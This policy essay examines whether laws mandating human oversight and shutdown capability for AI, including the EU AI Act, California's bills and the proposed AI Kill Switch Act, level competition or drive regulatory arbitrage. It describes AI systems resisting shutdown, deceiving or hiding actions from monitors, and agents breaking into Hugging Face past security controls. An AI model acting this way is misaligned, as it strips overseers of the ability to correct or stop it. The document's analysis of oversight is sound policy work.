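# Whether mandated human oversight of AI levels the playing field or drives regulatory arbitrage

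## What is at issue when the law requires human oversight of AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can watch what an AI system does, overrule it, change it or switch it off. Companies have mostly decided for themselves how much oversight to provide, but that is changing. The European Union wrote an oversight requirement into its AI Act of 2024, and a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut their systems down. Here, an oversight mandate means any legal requirement that an automated system be open to human supervision, override or shutdown.

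People who agree that oversight is worth having still disagree about how a mandate affects competition. Oversight costs money, and a firm that pays for it may lose business to one that does not. Some expect a mandate to solve this problem by imposing the same cost on every firm. Others expect the firms with the most to gain from skipping oversight to arrange their business so that the mandate doesn't apply to them.

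### Correctable systems and what they cost

A correctable AI system is one that people can supervise, override, modify or shut down without it resisting. Researchers usually call such a system "corrigible". Resistance is not a concern with simple software such as a spreadsheet, but researchers take it seriously for more capable systems. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

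Soares and colleagues worried that a shutdown button could give an AI system bad incentives. Suppose the system scores *v* for continuing its task and *s* for shutting down after someone presses the button. If *s* is lower than *v*, the system has a reason to mislead the person who might press it. If *s* is higher, the system has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Setting the two equal removes both incentives in the simplest model, but Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

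Ten years later Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, still found no published goals that were "both corrigible and competitive with alternatives", and proposed a way to convert nearly any goal into a correctable version without loss of performance. The tests were small, in simulated grid worlds and with language models that received the goal in their prompt. If the method carries over to large commercial systems, the engineering part of the cost shrinks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof that a system's net benefit and its corrigibility are logically independent. A useful system therefore need not be correctable, so firms cannot count on buyers to reward the effort automatically.

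The burdens of human oversight are mostly mundane. Firms have to pay reviewers, and work waits until a reviewer reaches it. A firm that keeps a person in the process gives up part of the saving that led it to automate, and its engineers have to build and test the controls. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists similar burdens for responsible development in general: money and time, a lost lead over rivals, weaker performance (its example is a speed limit on self-driving vehicles), and lost revenue from products that a firm decides not to build.

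The competitive penalty is the profit or market share a firm loses by keeping human oversight when its rivals do not. It may be small if customers can recognise a safer product and will pay more for it, though Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of complex AI can judge safety well. They also concede that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can learn from the front-runner's research. In those cases, delaying a product for safety costs the firm little.

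### Shutdown duties and supervision duties

A New Jersey petrol station is subject to two oversight rules. The first, in FindLaw's *New Jersey Statutes Title 34. Labor and Workmen's Compensation 34 § 3A-9*, requires a clearly marked switch, away from the pumps, that cuts their power in an emergency. This is a shutdown duty, which requires a working means of stopping or limiting a system, used only when needed. The second, in FindLaw's *New Jersey Statutes Title 34. Labor and Workmen's Compensation*, forbids attendants to let anyone else dispense fuel, so an employee handles every sale. This is a supervision duty, which requires a person to watch, review or approve what a system does while it operates. A state can require the switch without the attendant. For example, a rule published by the California Department of Industrial Relations requires a labelled emergency shutoff even at unattended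 stations.

Supervision usually costs more per decision because a switch costs about the same whether the station serves ten drivers or ten thousand. If installing and maintaining the switch costs *F* and the station makes *n* sales, the cost per sale is *F*/*n*, which shrinks as sales grow. An attendant who earns *w* an hour and spends *t* hours on each sale adds *w* × *t* to the cost of every sale. With AI, the gap can be very large. Reviewing every decision of a system that makes a million a day, at one minute each, would occupy about 2,000 full-time reviewers.

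Stopping an AI system can cost more than supervising it. Stopping one that a hospital depends on may do expensive harm, while a firm that has people review one decision in a thousand pays little for supervision. But requiring gas stations to use attendants does raise prices. Melo (2024), in *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices*, found that prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon, or about 50 cents on a twelve-gallon fill, in the Oregon counties where the state lifted such a requirement.

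Some laws combine the two duties. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reprinted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), calls for people who can monitor a high-risk system and override its output, and for a stop button or something similar.

A firm can also fake supervision more easily than it can fake a switch. Token oversight is human involvement that meets the wording of a rule but has no real influence on outcomes, as when a clerk approves whatever the screen recommends. European data protection authorities addressed this problem in their 2017 guidelines on automated decisions about individuals. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the guidelines call for oversight that is more than "just a token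 gesture", by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

It is hard to tell effective oversight from token oversight, and Langer and colleagues contrast two ways of checking. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been trained. A researcher can instead run an experiment to see whether overseers catch the system's errors and step in when they should. The checklist is cheap, but an auditor who relies on it may certify oversight that does not work. The experiment takes expertise and money, and its result may not hold in another workplace. The choice of method matters for competition as well as safety, because where a checklist is enough, a firm that pays for effective oversight has to compete with firms that pay only for the paperwork.

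### The two predictions

A level playing field is a market in which all rivals must meet the same requirement, so none gains by dropping it. The argument that a mandate would create one starts with a race between firms. Each firm might be willing to keep human oversight if it were sure the others would too. Without that assurance, one firm cuts back to get ahead, and its rivals cut back to catch up. Askell and colleagues argue that the firms end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

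They ask why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not race to the bottom in the same way. They answer that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the "bottom". A mandate could do the same for oversight. Customers or shareholders would still bear the cost, but it would no longer put a firm at a disadvantage, because its competitors would have to provide oversight too.

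The same paper also gives grounds for the opposite prediction. Private AI companies can generally relocate with ease, so national regulation might lead governments to compete for companies without making development any more responsible, though a note adds that such competition can also raise standards. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a firm's location, legal form or product design so that a stricter rule does not apply. A firm has reason to attempt it when complying would cost more than avoiding the rule, including moving expenses, lost customers and the chance that regulators extend the rule to reach it anyway. The firms most likely to leave are those for which oversight is most expensive, and they may be the ones legislators had in mind. Those that stay are then again at a disadvantage, because they compete with rivals that avoid this expense.

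Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a firm saves by avoiding oversight, how much escaping the mandate costs, and what share of the market can do it. A mandate can level the playing field among the firms that remain subject to it while others avoid it through regulatory arbitrage.

### How a rule reaches firms, and how firms escape it

How easily a firm can escape an oversight rule depends heavily on what triggers the rule. A location-based rule binds firms or activities situated in a territory, while a sales-based rule binds anyone who sells or deploys into the territory, wherever they are based. The distinction matters a great deal for software because a company can develop and run a model on one continent and serve customers on another, whereas a petrol station has to be where its customers are.

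Under a location-based rule, a foreign firm can sell the same service without the same burden, so the domestic firm is at a disadvantage even in its home market. A sales-based rule removes that disadvantage at home but not abroad, where rivals may sell systems without oversight, unless the domestic firm can also offer a cheaper version there.

In the preamble to the AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2024), the EU's legislators cite "a level playing field" as a reason to bind providers whether or not they are established in the Union. They also extend the Act to some systems operated entirely abroad, if the provider or deployer intends the output for use in the Union. Their example is a European company that sends data to a foreign contractor and gets back the results, which would avoid the rules if only the system's location counted. Companies that only use AI, however, come under the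 Act mainly by being established in the Union, so one statute can contain both rules that depend on where a company is established and rules that do not.

Firms can take three routes out:

- Moving the activity. A firm shifts its headquarters, research, testing or operations to a place with a laxer rule. Amazon's tests of delivery drones in Canada and Britain are a much-cited candidate. This works against location-based rules and does little against sales-based ones.
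- Withholding or delaying a product in the strict market. The firm stays where it is and gives up some customers, for a while or for good. A sales-based rule leaves this route open, at a price that rises with the size of the market.
- Changing the product or its legal category. The firm redesigns or relabels what it sells until the rule no longer covers it. The AI Act treats "real-time" facial recognition differently from recognition after the event, for example, and its drafters felt the need to state that a minor delay in processing should not let a firm slip from one category into the other.

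Changing a product's category can be a way around either type of rule. It may also be the hardest method for an outsider to spot, because the company closes no offices and keeps selling the product.

### What would count as evidence

If a mandate levels the playing field, firms that had skipped oversight should adopt it once the mandate takes effect, and firms that already had it should stop losing ground to them. Activity in the territory should hold roughly steady, and any added cost should appear across the whole market. Arbitrage would instead show up as activity shrinking under the strict rule and growing under the lax one, late launches in the strict market only for products the rule covers, or a cluster of new products just below a legal threshold.

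None of this means much without a comparison, because firms also choose places for their taxes, engineers and customers. Melo's petrol study is a useful model. At the start of 2018, Oregon allowed self-service petrol in counties with fewer than 40,000 people and kept the ban elsewhere. Melo compared the change in prices in those counties with the change in places the repeal did not affect, a method called difference-in-differences. A swing in the price of crude oil would affect both groups, so it would not distort the comparison.

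Firms may stay in a jurisdiction that requires human oversight of AI because the rule treats them all alike, but they may also stay because nobody enforces it or because token oversight satisfies it. Only the first reason supports the prediction that mandated oversight levels the playing field.

A company's threat to leave if a bill passes is weak evidence that it would, because it risks little by making the threat and gains if legislators believe it and soften the bill. If they do, nobody learns whether the company meant it. A company's public support for regulation deserves similar caution, since a company that has already paid for oversight gains when the law makes its rivals pay for it too. Governments also have positions to defend. When New Jersey's legislators reaffirmed their self-service ban in 1989, they declared that they found "no conclusive evidence" of a sustained price cut from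 self-service, according to the statute as reproduced in Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023). Melo's figure from small Oregon counties three decades later does not settle the matter for New Jersey, but it is at least a measurement, whereas the legislators were justifying a law they were about to pass.

Announced plans are somewhat better evidence than threats, though firms cancel plans, and a company leaving for cheaper land may prefer to blame a regulator. An observed move counts for more, because the firm has given up leases, staff or customers to make it. Even then the reason may be unclear. In a local radio column, *More Buc-ee's opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, Deminski (2026) blames New Jersey's rule that attendants must pump petrol for the absence of Buc-ee's, a Texas chain of giant petrol stations. But Buc-ee's has yet to open in most of the states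 that allow self-service, so the rule may not be the reason. The most persuasive evidence compares an observed change with what happened in similar firms or places that the rule did not affect.

Such evidence is still scarce for AI. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III, including those used in hiring and credit scoring, until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Nobody can yet compare conduct before and after those rules take effect, so the argument relies heavily on the longer record of mandates in other industries.

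## Which laws require oversight or shutdown capability, and whom do they bind?

As of early December 2026, most oversight mandates for AI have yet to take effect or are awaiting a vote. The European Union has enacted one but postponed it, while members of Congress and California's governor have proposed others. China also has rules on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Some older law already applies, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which since 2018 has let people demand human intervention in certain fully automated decisions about them, such as the refusal of a loan.

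The EU's duties depend mainly on what a system is for, so they cover a small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants. The American measures depend mainly on how much computing power went into a model and how much its owner earns, so they would bind a few very large companies but not the small firm.

### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Article 14 of the AI Act places the first duty on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the controls into the product, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

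The article lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure

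The stop button is the only shutdown requirement, and the others concern supervision. Requiring a "safe state" makes the engineering harder, because cutting power to a surgical robot mid-operation could do more harm than letting it finish.

Article 14 does not specify how many outputs a person must check or how long a check should last. A deployer could give its reviewer a few seconds per case and argue that this is enough. Whether it is depends on how strictly regulators read the word "effectively". The Act is more exact about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, which doubles the labour cost of checking each match. The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control.

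Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

Providers therefore spend mostly on design, and deployers on staff. A provider can pass some of the burden to its customers by specifying measures for them to carry out, but a product that needs less oversight should be easier to sell. Providers and deployers both risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

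### The AI Act's reach and its new dates

Like the preamble, Article 2 covers providers based on where they sell their systems and deployers mainly based on where they are located. The law firm Cooley describes the provider rule as applying globally. For systems operated abroad, the preamble refers to output intended for use in the EU, but Article 2 does not mention intention, so a foreign company might come under the Act because of what its customers do with the output.

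The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research and testing before a system goes on the market. A laboratory that keeps a powerful model for its own research therefore has no Article 14 duty, and a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has one only if the system counts as high-risk.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for Annex III systems, which include AI for education, law enforcement, hiring and credit. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, listed in Annex I, the delay is 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The information page *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives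 the same two intervals.

The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first group of duties would have applied. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance, which made the burden heavier than legislators had expected. The delay puts firms that had prepared for August 2026 at a competitive disadvantage, because they have already spent money that slower rivals can now put off spending for another sixteen months. Those firms may be less willing to prepare early next time.

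The same law narrows one route into the high-risk category. AI in a product can count as high-risk because it is a "safety component", and the preamble now ties that term to the purpose the provider gives the system, so providers have some room to choose a convenient description. The Commission may also limit particular AI Act requirements for products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection, so from 2028 some manufacturers may meet their oversight duties mainly through product law.

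### California: a veto, a disclosure law and a second attempt

In 2024, the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability but did not become law. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and any derivatives the developer controlled. The requirement did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, so a company that had published a model's weights (the numbers that allow anyone to run it) would not have had to recall them. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off a customer's resources.

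The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, with a lower threshold for modified versions of such models. Its definition of a developer set no territorial limit. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

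Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection would apply equally to most American proposals made since.

Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, in 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It mainly requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing the risks of their most advanced models, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, and the models are again those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a second Assembly analysis. The state's Attorney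 General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires neither shutdown capability nor human oversight. It does make a company's own promises enforceable, so a developer that includes an off switch in its framework has to keep one. But a rival can take on fewer obligations by promising less, which makes the law a weak way to level the playing field. SB 53 goes further than the AI Act in one respect, by requiring developers to also report on the catastrophic risks of models they use only internally.

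Governor Newsom returned to the shutdown idea on 18 September 2026 with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which instructs state agencies and puts no duty on companies. The order followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had got around companies' security controls. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) pointed out that it revived part of what Newsom had vetoed. The order told the Government Operations Agency to speed up the state's recent AI oversight laws, according to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026), and a panel of four experts worked on how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model.

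Their recommendations came out on 18 November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models, and they would have 48 hours to report a critical incident.

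A switch that exists only on paper would be harder to pass off as real in a demonstration than in a written assurance. The recommendations currently bind nobody. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Legislators cannot propose new bills until they return on 7 December. Any law that follows would have unusual reach for a state law because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, according to the executive order. If the law tied a duty to the location of a company's headquarters, these companies could not avoid it just by ending sales in the state.

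### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Under the text that Lieu's office posted, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would bind a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, or operates a product that contains such a system.
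- It offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

These figures could change because the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. A firm that kept its revenue just below $500 million therefore could not be sure of staying outside the law. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

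A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When the department writes the detailed rules, it must consider a graduated approach. A company might first slow the system or reduce its computing power, then disable one capability, and suspend or shut down the whole system only if the risk is serious enough. The options to be considered also include moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, which would reduce the damage to a hospital or bank that depends on the model.

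These provisions impose a shutdown duty, since they don't require anyone to watch the system as it works. The bill does require a company to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. But it doesn't separately require companies to look for incidents, so a company that monitors its systems poorly will have less to report.

An incident is covered if the system does any of the following: (1) interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down; (2) conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; (3) behaves in a way nobody intended and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage; or (4) pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Only the third requires actual harm.

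After such an incident the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Breaking the general rules would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million a day. At the lower maximum, a year of fines would total $730 million, more than the minimum revenue that brings a company under the bill. Minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery would not count.

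The definitions contain no territorial limit, and the revenue test counts American and foreign sales alike. American courts usually presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the bill would probably cover foreign companies only for the services they offer in the United States. An American company would have to keep its switch for customers everywhere. This difference between foreign and American companies should matter little for hosted services, since the same switch can serve every market.

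Agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the bill's link to that incident is looser than coverage often suggests. The posted draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The bill also might not have covered the case, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). A prosecutor could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an agent which has broken into another company is no longer in one. But the prosecutor would still have to explain how the bill covers an unreleased model, since it applies to technology that a company offers to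 others.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected chair of their caucus, wants it passed before the new Congress meets in January.

### How the Commerce Department shut down two Anthropic models

The sponsors cite a second case, in which the government stopped AI systems without a law designed for the purpose. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. Lieu's office calls this an awkward use of the law.

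Export controls restrict what foreign countries and foreign nationals can obtain. They are a poor fit for a model that endangers people at home, because the harm need not cross a border. They can also block too much, because a company that cannot reliably tell foreign users from American ones may have to close the service to everyone. The sponsors want Congress to replace such improvisation with rules that define incidents, set graduated steps and allow appeals.

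The episode also bears on the cost of a shutdown duty, because Anthropic could evidently take its models offline without any statute requiring it to have a switch. A company that runs its models on computers it controls may already have much of the required equipment, in which case the bill would mainly add procedures and government authority. A general duty to keep a switch would affect competition very differently from an order to use it, because the duty would apply to every covered company, while the order took two products away from one company and left its rivals free to serve the customers.

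Mark Beall, a supporter of the bill and president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers that competitors cannot. If he is right, oversight carries no competitive penalty for a mandate to remove, and firms should be building reliable shutdown switches without being told to. A mandate could still help if buyers cannot tell whether an advertised switch works.

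### Rival bills and the question of state law

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would require companies to build an emergency shutdown button for superintelligent models. Senator Rand Paul objected. He warned that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Because a single objection is enough to stop a bill under unanimous consent, the outcome shows little about how a majority would vote.

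Other senators were negotiating a broader bill that month. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) draws on Reuters reporting to describe a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks and a government power to block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. The power to block a release controls market entry, but it would not by itself oblige a company to keep a model correctable afterwards.

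The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which matters for California's plans. In the House, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A later outline from one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, would keep state laws that give more protection and override only weaker ones. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. With a federal minimum, companies might still face a stricter duty in California than elsewhere, which would give them a reason to avoid it. A single national rule would remove that difference within the country, but states could not then correct a weak federal rule.

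### Who should be able to order a shutdown?

Much of the opposition concerns the government's power to shut AI down and has little to do with the duty to maintain a shutdown capability. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains dangerously unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off, and when it is justified.

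The AI Kill Switch Act fairly clearly gives the power to order a shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Safeguards for companies are limited. A company has 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order and is automatically denied if the Secretary does not decide within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. A company that earns $10 billion a year from its model would lose about $137 million in revenue over five days offline, and the bill offers no compensation for a mistaken order.

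California's recommendations would let state officials step in only after a company refuses to contain its own system. The AI Act gives the stop button to the deployer's staff, who know the workplace but may see only a small part of what a model is doing worldwide. For general-purpose models, Article 93 separately lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

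Klaassen and Frazier's objection about what a shutdown covers is harder to answer. A company can stop a model on its own servers, but it cannot stop copies that other people run from downloaded weights. Thousands of businesses may also have built products on a single model, so shutting it down could disrupt many services. The graduated measures in the House bill help here, because the Secretary could order the company to suspend one account or one capability and leave the rest running.

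The bill can be criticized for allowing a shutdown both too late and too easily. The Secretary can act only after a covered incident has occurred, which may be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Lieu's office describes the power more broadly, as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The definition of a covered incident is also broad enough to include a model hiding one action from a monitor, even if nobody is harmed. In that case, the main protection against an excessive order is the requirement that action be proportionate, which officials would be interpreting in an emergency.

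A company that reports an incident gives the department grounds to shut its product down, while a rival that has noticed nothing keeps selling. Fines for failing to report encourage disclosure, but only if somebody finds out about the unreported incident.

Anthropic's experience with the export law shows that the government can already intervene under existing law. That strengthens the case for a statute that defines the grounds for intervention and provides a right of appeal, but it does not show whether this bill defines those grounds well. The table compares the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

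| Measure | Trigger | Kind of duty | Territorial reach | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk use | Supervision, plus a stop control | Sales-based for providers, mainly location-based for deployers; also covers output used in the EU | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Enacted; duties apply from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
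| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Shutdown | No territorial limit in the definition of developer | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Neither (disclosure and reporting) | No territorial limit in the definition of developer | $1 million per violation | In force since 2026 |
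| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Over $100 million in computing and at least $500 million in revenue | Shutdown | No territorial limit in the definitions | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for defying an order | In House committee |
| California recommendations of 18 November 2026 | Large AI systems, for the shutdown duty | Shutdown, plus independent testing | For legislation to settle | For legislation to settle | No bill yet |

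## When would a mandate remove the competitive penalty on overseen systems?

The European and American measures back their duties with fines. A fine changes what a company does only if breaking the rule would otherwise be profitable and someone is likely to notice, so its size alone is a poor guide to its effect. The following invented example uses illustrative numbers to show these conditions.

### Two firms that would both be better off with oversight

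Firms A and B sell competing AI systems. Each earns 10 (say, millions of dollars a year) while both keep human oversight. A firm that drops oversight saves 1. It also takes 3 from its rival, because its product becomes cheaper and reaches customers sooner. But its system causes more accidents, which on average cost the firm 1 and its rival 1.5, since a bad accident makes customers wary of both products.

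If A alone drops oversight, it earns 10 + 1 + 3 − 1 = 13, while B earns 10 − 3 − 1.5 = 5.5. If both drop it, the 3 that each takes from the other cancels out, and each earns 10 + 1 − 1 − 1.5 = 8.5.

| | B keeps oversight | B drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps oversight** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5.5, B earns 13 |
| **A drops oversight** | A earns 13, B earns 5.5 | A earns 8.5, B earns 8.5 |

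Dropping oversight raises A's profit from 10 to 13 if B keeps it, and from 5.5 to 8.5 if B drops it too. A gains 3 either way, and so does B, so both drop oversight and each earns 8.5 instead of the 10 each would earn if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The competitive penalty is also 3, because a firm that keeps oversight when its rival does not earns 5.5 instead of 8.5.

This result comes from the 3 that a firm takes from its rival by dropping oversight, not from the cost of oversight. Without that gain, the firm would save 1 and lose 1 to accidents, so it would have no reason to drop oversight.

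Whether the firms need a mandate depends on how much accidents cost them. Suppose that cost varies, but an accident always costs the rival one and a half times what it costs the firm that causes it. A firm that would lose more than 4 from its own accidents keeps oversight without any law, because dropping oversight would save it only 1 and take only 3 from its rival. If each firm's own losses are below 0.4, a mandate makes both poorer. Between 0.4 and 4, a mandate that works makes both richer. These figures leave out injuries to the public, which strengthen the case for a mandate but affect the firms' choices only if the firms have to pay for them.

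### How strict the mandate has to be

A firm gains 3 by dropping oversight, so a mandate works when the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 3. A fine of 20 with a 20% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 4, so both firms comply. With a 10% chance, the expected penalty is only 2, so both firms break the rule. Each then earns 8.5 − 2 = 6.5, less than it would earn without a mandate, and the public gets no more oversight than before.

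The regulator could raise the fine instead. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 30, or three years' profit. It would be less of a deterrent to a firm that would go bankrupt before paying that much. Better detection avoids this problem, but token oversight makes violations harder to detect, especially where inspectors rely on a checklist.

Detection matters less if firms can move abroad. Under a location-based rule, a firm that moves can still sell to the same customers, so it leaves if moving costs less than 3. Suppose moving would cost A 2 and B 5. A leaves and earns 13 − 2 = 11. B stays, complies and earns 5.5, compared with 8.5 if there were no mandate. A higher fine would not keep A from leaving, because the fine doesn't apply to firms abroad. If moving costs each firm 2, both leave, spending a total of 4 on moving, and the mandate produces no oversight.

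Moving doesn't help a firm avoid a sales-based rule. A firm with one design for all its markets has to keep oversight everywhere or give up the covered market. It complies if that market is worth more than 3, or 30% of its profit of 10. The true threshold is probably somewhat lower, since a firm that withdraws can no longer take its rival's customers there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford's account of how European rules spread abroad depends on markets large enough to make compliance worthwhile.

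A firm with a separate design for each market complies only where it must. Suppose the covered market provides 40% of its business and the gain from dropping oversight is proportional to sales. Dropping oversight everywhere else then brings in 60% of 3, or 1.8, so a second version is worthwhile if maintaining it costs less than that. Supervision is often easy to separate by market, since a firm can assign reviewers only to its European customers. A shutdown switch is part of the system itself, and removing it for other markets would save little. A sales-based shutdown duty is therefore more likely than a supervision duty to affect how a firm operates elsewhere.

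### What the models of AI races add

The example assumes two identical firms that choose once and know all the payoffs. Researchers have dropped some of these assumptions, and their conclusions about regulation depend on which ones they drop.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is how much each team minds losing to another, and μ is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. If *e* and μ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety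 level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

All the teams cut safety equally, so none becomes more likely to win. The model has no regulator, but it is easy to add one. A law that made both of two teams take full precautions would leave each with an even chance of winning and remove the risk. If the law bound only one team, the other would do best to lower its safety to about 0.82. It would then win two races out of three, and the chance of disaster would be about 12%. This would be unfair to the team that obeys, but the chance of disaster would still be much lower than the 50% without a law.

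Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) are more doubtful about regulation in *To regulate or not*. In their model, safe developers pay a cost and move at a speed of 1. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed *s*, but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more. In a short race for a very large prize, if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, developers as a group do better when all are safe, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

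The 3 in the second formula comes from how the prize is divided. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and, on average, half of it against an unsafe one, for a total of one and a half prizes. A safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. The unsafe strategy therefore earns three times as much before accounting for speed and setbacks.

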